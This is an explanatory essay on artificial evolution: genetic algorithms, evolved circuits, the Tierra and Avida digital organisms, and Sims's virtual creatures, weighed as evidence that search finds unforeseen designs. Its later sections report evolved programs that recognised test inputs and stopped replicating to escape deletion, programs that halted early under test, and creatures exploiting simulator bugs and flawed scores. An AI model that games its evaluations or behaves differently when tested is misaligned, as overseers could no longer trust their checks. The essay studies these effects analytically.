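# Evolved circuits and digital organisms as evidence that search finds designs no engineer would conceive

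## What artificial evolution is, and what is claimed for it

Artificial evolution is a search method in which a computer program repeatedly copies candidate designs with random changes and keeps the ones that do better. Since the early 1990s researchers have used it to produce electronic circuits, simulated animals and programs that copy themselves, and some of the results surprised them. Engineers, and later writers on artificial intelligence, have cited these results as evidence that automated search finds designs no engineer would conceive. Some of the writers on artificial intelligence also expect a mind produced by search to be just as foreign to us.

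In *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces artificial evolution to the 1950s and 1960s, when several people independently tried using evolution to solve engineering problems. Ingo Rechenberg, for example, used it to tune the measurements of devices such as airfoils. John Holland invented the genetic algorithm, now the most common form of artificial evolution, at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. He wanted instead to describe formally how living things adapt.

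### Copying, changing and selecting

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in listing three conditions for evolution: replication, variation, and differences in how well the variants do. Evolution in this sense does not depend on DNA, because a program can meet all three conditions by copying a piece of data in memory, altering the copy at random, and letting some copies leave more descendants than others.

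The data has to describe a design. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives the example of a robot that must travel from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits code each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits describes a whole journey. The string is the genotype, the coded description, and the journey is the phenotype, the working thing built from it. A fitness function, a rule that scores each candidate automatically, measures how close the robot ends up to the exit. Whoever writes that rule needs to know where the exit is, but not how to get there.

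A genetic algorithm works on a population of genotypes at once. Mitchell's textbook gives an example small enough to follow by hand, with four eight-bit strings, each scored by the number of ones it contains.

| First generation | Ones | Second generation | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 00000110 | 2 | E: 10110000 | 3 |
| B: 11101110 | 6 | F: 01101110 | 5 |
| C: 00100000 | 1 | C: 00100000 | 1 |
| D: 00110100 | 3 | B′: 01101110 | 5 |

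The program begins with four random strings and selects parents from among them. One common method gives each string a slice of a roulette wheel in proportion to its score, so B gets half the wheel, D a quarter, A a sixth and C a twelfth. Over four spins, the expected number of times a string is chosen is its score divided by the population's average. For B, which scored 6 against an average of 3, that is two. Suppose the spins pair B with D and then B with C. By chance, A leaves no offspring, although it scored better than C.

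The next step is crossover. With some probability (0.7 here), the program cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the pieces. B and D, cut after the first bit, yield 10110100 and 01101110. B and C are not crossed, so their offspring are exact copies. The last step is mutation, which flips each bit with a small probability (0.001 here). To show the step, Mitchell supposes two flips, many more than that rate would usually give in 32 bits. One turns 10110100 into E, and the other turns the copy of B into B′.

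The average score has risen from 3 to 3.5, but the best string is gone. To prevent such losses, some programs always copy the best candidate unchanged, a practice called elitism. Even without it, the next generation can still produce a string that scores as well. If the program pairs E and F and cuts them after the fourth bit, one offspring is 10111110, which again has six ones, in an arrangement that no earlier string had.

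It is less settled why the procedure works as well as it does. Holland explained it in terms of fragments of strings. If the strings carrying a fragment score above average, the fragment's copies multiply each generation by the ratio of those strings' average score to the population's, minus the copies that crossover and mutation break up. Short fragments are broken up least, and crossover can join good ones together. Mitchell's 1995 overview calls this the traditional theory and notes that its assumptions may fail in real genetic algorithms. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, University of Sussex, 1995) argued that the theory suits hardware badly when the number of components is not fixed. In that case, the population soon consists of near-identical relatives, like a species, and progress comes mostly from mutation, at a rate of about one to five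 mutations per genotype.

### The size of a design space

The design space is the set of all designs a given coding can describe. With n bits there are 2ⁿ genotypes. A program could score all 256 genotypes of eight bits, but each added bit doubles the number.

Mitchell's 1995 overview describes how Robert Axelrod, also at Michigan, evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Axelrod's strategies played repeatedly and based each move on the previous three turns. There are 64 possible histories of three turns, so a strategy needs 64 bits to set its reply to each, plus six for an imagined history to use on the opening move. Seventy bits allow about 10²¹ strategies. A run of 50 generations with 20 strategies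 each tested 1,000 of them.

The disproportion is far greater for circuits. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson evolved a tone detector, a circuit that tells a low tone from a high one, using genotypes of 1,800 bits. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible genotypes of that length, a number with 542 digits. A population of 50 over 5,000 generations tests at most 250,000 candidates, less than one in 10⁵³⁶ of the space.

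The figure 2ⁿ counts descriptions, many of which may build things that behave alike, and Thompson and his co-authors expect some bits of a genotype to have no effect on the outcome. Even so, blind sampling would be hopeless at this scale. Instead, each generation starts from the survivors of the last one and tries their near neighbours, on the assumption that a design close to a good one is more likely than usual to be good. Biologists picture this as movement over a fitness landscape, with genotypes as positions and scores as heights. A population tends to climb, but it can get stuck on a local peak, from which every small step leads down.

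The score has to reward small steps. Thompson reports that his earlier attempts failed when the scoring registered only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between a logical 1 and a logical 0. He succeeded with a measure that gave credit for slight differences. Not every step has to be an improvement, though. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a two-bit genotype that scores only when both bits are 1. Moving from 00 to 01 gains nothing, but it puts 11 one mutation away. In a space with many dimensions, such neutral steps can form long paths, and a population that drifts along them is much less likely to get stuck than the picture of hills and valleys suggests.

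The result of an evolutionary run depends on where it starts, how scores differ between similar designs, and how designs are encoded. A run cannot reach a design that the encoding cannot describe, so claims that search ranges over all possible designs need qualification.

### A researcher's score, or open competition

For the robot, the bit strings and the tone detector, somebody wrote the fitness function, the rule for scoring candidates, beforehand. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals to mate. Engineers who use artificial evolution usually work this way. The characteristic failure is the exploit, a solution that scores highly through a flaw in the fitness function or the simulator without doing what the engineer wanted.

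The other arrangement has no target and no explicit fitness function. Self-copying programs compete for processor time or memory, and the ones that leave more copies become common. Researchers call these programs digital organisms and use them mainly to study evolution. The researcher still chooses the rules of the programs' environment.

Axelrod ran an experiment of each kind. In the first, every strategy played against the same eight opponents, all written by people. Most of the evolved strategies resembled Tit for Tat, the simple strategy that had won his earlier tournaments by cooperating first and then repeating the other player's last move. But the genetic algorithm often found strategies that scored substantially higher than Tit for Tat. Mitchell warns against calling them better than anything people had designed, because they scored highly by exploiting weaknesses in several of the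 eight opponents and might do poorly against others. In the second experiment, the strategies played only one another. Cooperators died out at first, but after 10 to 20 generations strategies that returned cooperation and punished defection took over.

A high score depends on both the design and the test. It can show that search outperformed people on that test without showing that the design is one anyone would want to use.

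### How engineers design, and why a search need not

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands say that people find complex systems hard to design and that their main aid is "Divide and Conquer". Thompson describes this method in three steps in his paper on the tone detector. The engineer breaks the system into parts small enough to understand one at a time, restricts how the parts can affect each other so that their interactions are also understandable, and then repeats both steps at higher levels, treating finished assemblies as parts.

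Digital electronics shows what the restrictions are for. A transistor's voltages vary continuously, but a digital designer treats it as a switch that is either on or off. That simplification holds only if the circuit keeps every transistor fully on or fully off, except during the brief moments of switching, and if nothing else in the circuit responds to those moments. Designers therefore use a clock, a regular signal that makes the parts of a chip wait until their neighbours have settled. Such design rules exclude many circuits, some of which might work well, because the designer's model can't predict what they will do. Thompson writes that to design without the restrictions, a person would have to solve coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon at every stage of the work.

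A search that looks only at results doesn't need to predict how a design will behave. It builds each candidate, measures its output, and keeps or discards it. The parts can interact in any way, and nobody has to know how. This argument applies in full only to what Thompson calls intrinsic evolution, which means scoring each candidate circuit on a real chip. The chip is usually a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose cells and connections are set by rewritable memory bits. If a simulator does the scoring, the designer's simplifications still limit the search, because a candidate can use only the physics programmed into the simulator, including any mistakes in it.

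Evolved designs can have structure even when evolution is free from the rules. Thompson and colleagues discuss Wagner's proposal that evolution favours a kind of modularity, because a mutation is more likely to help if it affects only one function. Repetition and symmetry can also be useful, as in a retina made of many similar units. They conclude that modules may well appear, though perhaps not the ones an engineer would choose.

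The restrictions also have a benefit, because a circuit that relies only on transistors being on or off will work on any chip of the same type, within its tolerances. Thompson concedes that a circuit evolved without the restrictions can become too closely tailored to the exact conditions in which it evolved, and he calls this the outstanding problem of the approach.

### What "no engineer would conceive it" can mean

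People use the phrase for at least three different properties, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

An unanticipated design is one that its experimenters did not expect. Lehman and colleagues collect examples of such designs and say that surprise is subjective, so an experimenter's own report is reasonable evidence of it. They add that hindsight bias leads readers to underrate how surprising a result was. But a person can fail to foresee a design and still understand it as soon as they see it, and many of the collected cases can be explained after the fact. Surprise also depends on how hard anyone had thought about the problem beforehand.

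A design is outside engineering practice if the rules of the trade forbid it or never lead to it, whether or not anyone can understand it. The test is a comparison with what trained people do, not how the experimenter feels about the design. Thompson was looking for designs of this kind. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, 1999) puts forward three hypotheses: that conventional methods keep to constrained regions of the space of possible circuits, that evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the regions beyond, and that in practice they can produce designs there that are in some sense better. Thompson judges the first two true but calls the third only "a good working one", with radically unconventional circuits of practical use "in sight" but not yet achieved.

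Engineering practice also changes, and engineers sometimes depart from it themselves. Thompson cites Grey Walter, whose electromechanical "tortoises" of 1949 drew sophisticated behaviour from very few components by letting them interact more freely than was customary, and Carver Mead, who built analogue chips around what semiconductor structures naturally do. Thompson thinks it reasonable to claim that his evolved circuit takes up much less silicon than a human designer would have needed, but he grants that such claims "are always open to attack from genius designers". It is fairly easy to show that no engineer did make a particular design, but the claim that none would have is about people who have not tried.

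A design is not understood if part of how it works remains unexplained after study. The account of engineering above gives a reason to expect such designs. Explaining a machine usually means identifying its parts and saying what each one does, and a search that never divided the task need not produce parts that can be explained this way. A circuit that nobody has analysed does not belong in this category, and a design that does can leave it when somebody finds the explanation.

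Either of these properties can occur without the other. A trick that surprises everyone may be trivial to explain, and a researcher who deliberately drops the design rules, as Thompson did, may fully expect a circuit that breaks them and still be unable to say how it works.

The claim about minds starts from whichever of these properties a writer has in mind and adds two assumptions. The first is that capable artificial minds will be found by search rather than written by hand. Mitchell reported in 1995 that many researchers already thought the rules underlying intelligence were too complex to encode from the top down, and preferred to let complex behaviour emerge from simple rules, for example through evolutionary computation. The second assumption is that what holds for a small circuit evolved under a narrow score also holds for a mind, so that a system could be as capable as a person and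 reach its results, or choose its goals, in ways that people would neither predict nor recognise.

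## Programs that copy themselves: Tierra and Avida, 1991 to 2003

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to study evolution in a computer without choosing which programs reproduce. In a genetic algorithm, the simulator applies the selection rule and does the copying. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued that this kind of selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". He built a system called Tierra, Spanish for Earth, in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. His standard for the system was that synthetic life should evolve structures its creator had neither designed nor preconceived.

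### The machine and the first program

Tierra runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Ray used one for three reasons. Programs evolving directly on real hardware might turn into viruses that were hard to eradicate, and they would become obsolete along with the hardware. Ordinary machine code is also brittle, meaning that almost any random change to a working program breaks it.

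To make the code less brittle, Ray borrowed two features from molecular biology. The first was a small instruction set. Ordinary machine instructions include numbers, such as the address to jump to, and if every combination counts as a separate instruction, the set becomes enormous. Ray put the total at about 10¹¹ for one version of the language of Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a shared memory. Tierra has 32 instructions with no numbers attached, so its set is close in size to the genetic code.

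The second feature was addressing by template. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing, and Ray wrote them as 0 and 1. A jump instruction comes with a short pattern of these, such as 0001. The machine searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, here 1110, and execution continues from there. Ray compared this to protein molecules, which find each other by matching shapes rather than by position.

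All the programs share one block of memory, which Ray called the soup. In most runs it held 60,000 instructions. Each program has exclusive write access to its own stretch of the soup and to one more stretch that it can reserve for an offspring, but any program can read and run its neighbours' code.

The programs take turns on the processor. Ray could set how the length of a turn depended on the length of the program, and this determined whether selection favoured short programs, long ones or neither. When programs fill about 80 per cent of the soup, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. Errors move a program up the queue, so faulty programs tend to die early, but the risk of deletion also rises with age. Variation comes from random bit flips in the soup, copying errors, which occur at a higher rate, and instructions that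 occasionally misfire.

Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. He had first written it to debug the simulator, and it could only copy itself. Forty-eight of its instructions only form templates, patterns such as 1111, which marks its beginning, 1110, which marks its end, and 1100, which marks the start of its copy procedure. The ancestor finds its two ends, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves that much memory, and calls the copy procedure, which copies one instruction at a time. A final instruction splits off the offspring and gives it its own instruction pointer, which marks the next instruction to run. After the machine had executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs filled the soup.

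### How a parasite copies itself

Within the first few million instructions of a typical run, programs appeared that could not reproduce alone. Ray showed how changing a single bit can produce such a program, 45 instructions long.

1. The mutation changes the template at the start of the copy procedure from 1100 to 1110, the pattern that marks the program's end.
2. When the program measures itself, it now arrives at a length of 45 and not 80.
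3. It reserves 45 places and copies only its first 45 instructions, so the offspring has no copy procedure.
4. The offspring still contains the call to that procedure. Finding no match in its own code, the machine searches the neighbouring memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away.
5. If a complete program lies within that range, the offspring's instruction pointer moves into the neighbour's copy procedure. The offspring's own registers (small stores in its virtual processor) hold its address and length, so the borrowed code copies the offspring.

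The host loses nothing directly, because the parasite uses its own processor time. But the parasite has less to copy, so it multiplies faster under selection for small size. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in the cycles that ecologists describe for predators and prey.

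Some programs of 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it multiplied a little and then died out, whereas parasites and ancestors coexisted indefinitely. Ray did not explain the resistance, but Lehman and colleagues later described a general mechanism in which a host escapes if its templates no longer complement the parasite's. One parasite of 51 instructions, a single step away from the 45-instruction parasite, could however live alongside resistant hosts, although 14 others of the same length could not. Ray concluded only that it had evolved "some way to circumvent the immunity".

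Other programs, called hyper-parasites, used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. One had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. Its copy procedure doesn't return control to the caller, so a parasite's processor that enters it never leaves. After each copy, the hyper-parasite measures itself again, which overwrites the parasite's registers with the hyper-parasite's address and length. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite.

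Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left populations of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then spread in these populations. They could copy themselves only in groups, because each program made a jump that landed in the tail of a similar neighbour, and execution continued from there into the program's own beginning. Cheaters of 27 instructions later settled between two such neighbours and captured the instruction pointer as it passed.

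### Avida and the hardest logic function

Tierra's programs did nothing but reproduce. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used a related platform, Avida, to test whether a complicated ability unrelated to copying could evolve by small steps. Darwin had worried about whether the eye could have evolved this way.

Each population began as 3,600 identical copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Copying errors supplied variation, and each offspring replaced a neighbouring program or its own parent. Every program received processor time in proportion to its length, multiplied by rewards for computing logic functions on 32-bit strings. Avida's only logic instruction is nand, which gives a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else, so programs have to build every other logic function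 from it.

The researchers rewarded nine functions, doubling the reward for each additional nand a function needs. The two easiest functions doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, needs at least five nands and multiplied a program's speed by 32. It gives a 1 at every position where two strings agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

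| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 different sets of rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under each, so no particular simpler function was necessary. Without any reward for simpler functions, EQU never evolved, even though those populations tested about 21 million genotypes each on average, compared with 12 million where all nine functions earned rewards.

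Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps to be useful. This is a good reply for biology, where simpler abilities are often useful in themselves. The experiment needs more careful interpretation as evidence that search is inventive, because the researchers chose the target and set the graded rewards that led to it.

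They also traced the complete line of descent in one successful population. EQU first appeared at the 111th step, counting only births in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU was among the most harmful. It destroyed the ability to compute NAND, one of the easiest functions, and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever carried that genotype, and one further mutation turned it into a program that computed EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so the mutation was a necessary part of the design. They found the same dependence in two of the other 22 successful populations.

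Lehman and colleagues simplify this in their retelling, saying that two mutations that each halved fitness made EQU possible. In the 2003 paper, both mutations belong to the single traced lineage, and the researchers showed that the second was necessary but did not show this for the first. The mutation immediately after the first repaired the damage it had done.

The finished program had 60 instructions. EQU depended on 35 of them, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. This reuse explains how a single mutation could complete a function that depended on so many parts.

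### Ofria's organisms

The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes an account by Charles Ofria, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, of another experiment with digital organisms. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A lineage can do well under such conditions because it performs rewarded tasks and so replicates faster, or because mutations do it less damage. Ofria wanted to study the second effect alone, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and left the rest in the population.

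Replication rates stayed level at first and then, to Ofria's surprise, began to rise. He found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, and that they had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating. Such an organism seemed not to replicate in the test, so the system kept it, and it replicated at its improved rate in the main population.

Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, though the organisms need not have intended anything. The system deleted mutants that tested as fast, so the only fast mutants left were those that did not. Such a mutant needed only code that behaved differently when it received particular values.

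Ofria next gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs that organisms met in the main population. This helped, but replication rates kept improving because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and those that passed then replicated faster than their ancestors. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors, so one lucky measurement no longer protected a lineage.

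The story comes from the experimenter himself, who gave no program listings or count of how often it happened. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) provides counts for something very similar. Its simulations first test whether a program can compute a polynomial. A program that passes is more likely to interact with another program, which is its opportunity to reproduce, but each step of computing during the test reduces that likelihood. The test places its input, a number from 0 to 15, in a register that always holds zero during interactions. In a minority of simulations, programs evolved that checked this register and halted early if it held anything but zero. The behaviour became more common as the researchers raised the penalty for each step, although the correlation across 800 runs was weak (0.21). Halting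 early saved steps rather than concealing anything, but these programs too had evolved to behave differently under test.

### How much of this was new

Besides writing the ancestor, Ray made two design choices without which the parasites could not have existed. He let every program run its neighbours' code, and he let a program's search for a template continue beyond that program's boundary. In his paper, he acknowledges that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible, and he gives parasite and host as an example. But he wrote that after seeing the results. In 1992 he told the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, that he had "no idea that Tierra would get all these different types". According to Lehman and colleagues, he had expected to spend perhaps years tinkering, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

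The parasites were unanticipated designs, but Ray could fully explain the first one, which was the ancestor's first 45 instructions with one bit changed. Biologists already knew of parasites, parasites of parasites, and cheats in cooperative groups, and programmers had long written programs that call code stored elsewhere.

A less familiar design appeared in a run where the programs lost the template that marked their end. They calculated their length by doubling the distance from their beginning to a template in their middle. This method has no obvious counterpart in biology, though anyone who reads the code can follow it.

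Neither system shows search beating a skilled programmer. *Messenger* reported that the smallest self-copying program to evolve in Tierra had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor Ray wrote. But Ray called that ancestor "not a particularly clever" creature, and he had not been trying to write the shortest program possible.

The Avida researchers tried to write a short program for EQU and needed 19 instructions. By their count, the 23 evolved versions used between 17 and 43, with a median of 28. Lehman and colleagues repeat that range, but the lowest figure is misleading. The researchers counted instructions by disabling them one at a time, which misses redundant code, and the 17-instruction program contained some. The evolved programs were under little pressure to be short, since longer ones received more processor time.

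*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a scale of novelty by Banzhaf and colleagues that helps to place these results.

 

Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish three kinds of novelty. Variation is change that an existing model of a system already covers, innovation requires changing the model, and transformation requires changing the terms in which the model is written. They call a system open-ended only if it keeps producing both innovation and transformation. Each new genotype in Tierra is variation. The parasites are arguably innovation, because a model in which every program copies itself no longer describes the population. Tierra produced no transformation, if that means a change in the 32 instructions or in the rules for sharing time and memory, which stayed as Ray had written them.

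### How long novelty continues

Ray's longest Tierra runs show long periods of little change, although he described evolution in the system as open-ended. When selection favoured neither large nor small programs, those of 80 to 89 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million executed instructions. In runs of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, Ray had not seen such communities shift to much larger or smaller sizes. When he made selection favour large programs, their length usually levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, although in one run it passed 23,000.

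Later work has not settled how to judge such a record. *TerraLingua* (2026) defines open-ended evolution as the continued production of novel and increasingly complex outcomes without settling into equilibrium. It notes that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, even though they cannot fully anticipate the kinds of novelty an open-ended system will produce. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no full consensus on a definition and notes that some measures make sense only in Avida. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity.

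The experiment by Cicala and colleagues bears on two of the doubts about Tierra and Avida. It had no hand-written ancestor, and its programs were in the machine code of a real microprocessor, the Z80. The researchers filled a grid with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long. When two programs interacted, the system joined them end to end and ran the result, so copying happened only if the code did it. Self-copying programs reliably emerged. The first to dominate used nearly all of their 32 bytes for copying. Later ones needed only a few bytes, because they used a Z80 instruction for copying blocks of memory. When the researchers removed that instruction and its close relatives, programs evolved a loop around another instruction that copies one byte at a time. People had still written the instruction set, and the winning programs used it much as a programmer would.

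The experiment also supports the conclusion drawn from the 2003 control runs. When the whole population worked on a single polynomial, it solved at most the 15 simplest of the 32 tasks, and partial credit for near misses made no significant difference. Populations did much better when the researchers divided them among the 32 tasks and let one interaction in twenty draw its partner from anywhere, because solutions to easier tasks could then spread to niches with harder ones. Cicala and colleagues note that the tasks all belong to one simple class and that the 32-byte program length limits complexity. A version in which the system did the copying solved more of the harder tasks, so evolving the means of reproduction did not improve the search.

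Some systems do keep growing. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews models in which a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into an arbitrary-looking number, scores patterns of any size, so larger patterns always offer new chances of a higher score. The original version had limited growth. A version without space grew without limit but lost diversity, and a first attempt on a grid neither adapted nor grew. A later grid version kept adapting and growing while staying diverse. In a much larger space, however, it could shift into a state where patterns succeed by size alone, partly because the procedure for choosing competitors picks large patterns more often. Complexity here means the number of cells in a pattern, and patterns do nothing except score and replicate, so unlimited growth in these models does not amount to a continuing supply of new abilities.

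*Digital Red Queen* (2026) returns to Core War, whose programs Ray had dismissed as unlikely ever to evolve, and uses a language model to propose new ones. Starting from a single program, the model evolves another that defeats it, then repeats the process over many rounds in an arms race. The programs were under pressure to converge on a single general-purpose behaviour, which the paper compares to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. Core War can in principle run any computation, so a shortage of possible designs did not cause the convergence.

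## Karl Sims's virtual creatures, 1994

Karl Sims, of the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, evolved creatures made of rectangular blocks connected by joints, which swim, crawl and hop in a simulated world. Anyone can judge them by eye, whereas someone has to read the code of the short programs in Tierra and Avida to see what is new about them. In 1994 Sims published two papers about his creatures and a four-minute film, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. Lehman and colleagues rank the creatures among the most iconic products of digital evolution.

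Sims came to the subject from computer graphics. Animators who set the position of every limb control every detail but struggle to make the movement physically plausible. Simulating forces makes the movement look right, but animators then have to find the forces that make each new body walk. Other researchers had already used automatic search to find such forces for two-dimensional stick figures that people had designed, and Sims used search to design the body as well.

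### A genotype that grows a body

In Sims's system, each creature's genotype is a directed graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node specifies a block's dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to the previous block, and how far that joint can turn. Each arrow specifies the next block's position on the surface of the previous one, its angle and scale, and whether it is a mirror image. To build a creature, the program makes the block for a starting node, then follows the arrows, adding a block each time it reaches a node.

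Several arrows can lead to the same node, and an arrow can lead back to a node the program has already used, so limbs can repeat. Suppose a trunk node has two arrows to a limb node, one of them mirrored, and the limb node has an arrow to itself with a limit of three segments. The program builds a trunk with a matching pair of limbs, each a chain of three segments. If a mutation lengthens the block the limb node describes, all six segments get longer. An arrow can also apply only at the end of a chain, which produces tails and hand-like parts.

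Each node of the first graph holds its own sensors, neurons and effectors, so the control system is a second graph nested inside it. Sensors register the angle of a joint, contact with a face of the block, or the direction of a light. Effectors apply force at a joint, up to a maximum that depends on the cross-section of the blocks it connects. Each neuron between them applies one of 23 functions, such as a sum, a comparison, a memory or a repeating wave. Sims thought the result might look more like a computer program than a typical neural network. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on soft robots, simplifies these controllers to multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of identical units in layers, without the feedback loops and built-in oscillators that Sims's creatures could have.

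When the program copies a block, it also copies the control circuit inside, so each repeated limb has its own controller, which can exchange signals with the controllers in neighbouring blocks. A single group of neurons outside the blocks can coordinate the whole body. One evolved swimmer paddles with four similar flippers, and parts of its control system repeat because they came from the same part of the genotype.

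### How a run worked

Sims began with randomly generated graphs. The program threw out creatures with too many blocks, or with blocks that stayed stuck inside one another, and tested the others for about ten seconds of simulated time. A population usually had 300 creatures. The best-scoring fifth survived into the next generation, and their offspring filled the other 240 places. The highest scorers produced the most offspring.

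The program made 40 per cent of the offspring by copying a single parent, 30 per cent by crossover and 30 per cent by grafting. For crossover, it lined up the parents' nodes instead of bits. For grafting, it copied one parent and redirected one of its arrows, chosen at random, to a node of the other parent, so the offspring received that node and everything that grew from it. Mutation could alter a measurement, redirect an arrow or add a node.

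The graphs could gain nodes, so the design space had no fixed size, unlike a space of bit strings of a set length. But every creature was still built from blocks connected by joints of seven possible types.

Each run lasted 50 to 100 generations. A 100-generation run took about three hours on a CM-5 parallel computer with 32 processors and produced about 24,000 creatures. Sims scored the creatures in four ways.

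| Task | What the score rewarded | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Distance from the start per unit of time, with the end of the test counting most | Many simple paddlers and tail-waggers; some creatures with sculling limbs or rows of flippers; water snakes |
| Walking | Horizontal speed over the ground | Shufflers and hobblers, inchworms, crawlers with legs, a few hoppers |
| Jumping | Greatest or average height of the creature's lowest part | Simple jumpers, with less variety than in swimming or walking |
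| Following a light | Average speed towards the light from several positions | Swimmers and walkers that steered, some with fins; others that failed to turn when the light was in certain places |

Within one run, the population often converged on similar creatures, but separate runs could produce completely different ways of moving. Sims therefore ran the search many times, inspected the most successful creatures from each run and published a selection. The variety among the published creatures comes partly from repeating the search and partly from his choice of what to show. He did not report how often each strategy appeared, so it is unclear how unusual the hoppers were.

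### Hard to invent, or hard to build

Sims wrote that some of the strategies "would be difficult to invent or build by design". The claim about building is easy to accept, because making even one simulated body crawl or run took careful work on a control algorithm, and each new body or behaviour required that work again. His program produced working bodies and controllers in an afternoon.

The creatures are weaker support for the claim that search finds designs no engineer would conceive. Sims compared them to water snakes, lizards and inchworms, and biologists would recognise the paddlers too. The least familiar were walkers that wagged a limb in the air to rock themselves forward. Few designers would think of this, perhaps because few would start with such a body, but it is easy to see how it works by watching one.

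The coding scheme may explain part of the creatures' resemblance to animals. A short genotype can describe mirrored and repeated limbs, and the oscillators among the neuron functions make rhythmic movement easy to find. The physics of movement may explain the rest. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, by Tim Taylor and Colm Massey, describes a study in which Bongard and Paul evolved crawling creatures and found that those with more left-right symmetry tended to move more efficiently.

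Sims also wrote that artificial evolution allows systems "to increase in complexity beyond our understanding". His evidence was that it can be hard to work out exactly how an evolved controller operates, and that some of its components may do nothing. He saw it as an advantage of the method that nobody needs to understand the controllers. But he did not report trying to analyse one and failing, and he could draw the whole control system of the four-flippered swimmer in one diagram. These controllers were only unexamined, and his claim that evolved systems would exceed human understanding was a prediction about larger ones.

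### High scores by unwanted means

Sims warned in his first paper that evolving creatures would "inevitably" exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, and even rounding errors. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, later gave the details.

When Sims first tried to evolve walking creatures, he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. The simulator modelled the falls correctly, but the score counted falling as travel. Sims fixed this by running the simulation before each test, with friction and muscle forces switched off, until the creature had collapsed as far as it would go. In a different simulator, Peter Krcah's creatures achieved high jumping scores with tall, pole-like bodies that toppled over.

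Two other exploits did depend on errors in the simulator. It advanced time in small steps, at first using Euler's method, which treats the rates of change at the start of a step as constant throughout the step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors could accumulate when movement was fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly and gained energy from these errors, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The system Sims described in print used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the step. The other error was in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own blocks together in a particular way, the simulator threw it into the air. Sims corrected this too.

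*The Power of Simulation*, Katherine Hayles's 1999 essay on the film, describes what may be the same collision error differently. In her version, creatures grew paddle-like appendages and propelled themselves by striking their own bodies with them, because of a mistake in how the simulator conserved momentum. In both accounts a creature gains motion just by striking itself, but the later account describes jumping rather than travel. Sims's website has outtakes from these experiments, titled "Virtual Creature Bloopers".

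All of these creatures surprised Sims. The ones that moved by falling would also work outside the computer, though they would have no practical use. The twitching swimmers and self-striking jumpers moved in ways that would work only in that version of the program.

### The same system on ordinary computers

Few researchers followed Sims in evolving body and controller together during the rest of the 1990s. Taylor and Massey suggest this was because he had a parallel computer and had written his own physics simulator. By 1999 they could use a commercial physics engine and ordinary PCs, on which a run took four to eight hours. They kept the nested graphs and the population of 300, but used rounded cylinders instead of blocks. Sims's effectors applied force directly, while theirs applied torque to move a joint towards a target position. Useful movements evolved much faster as a result.

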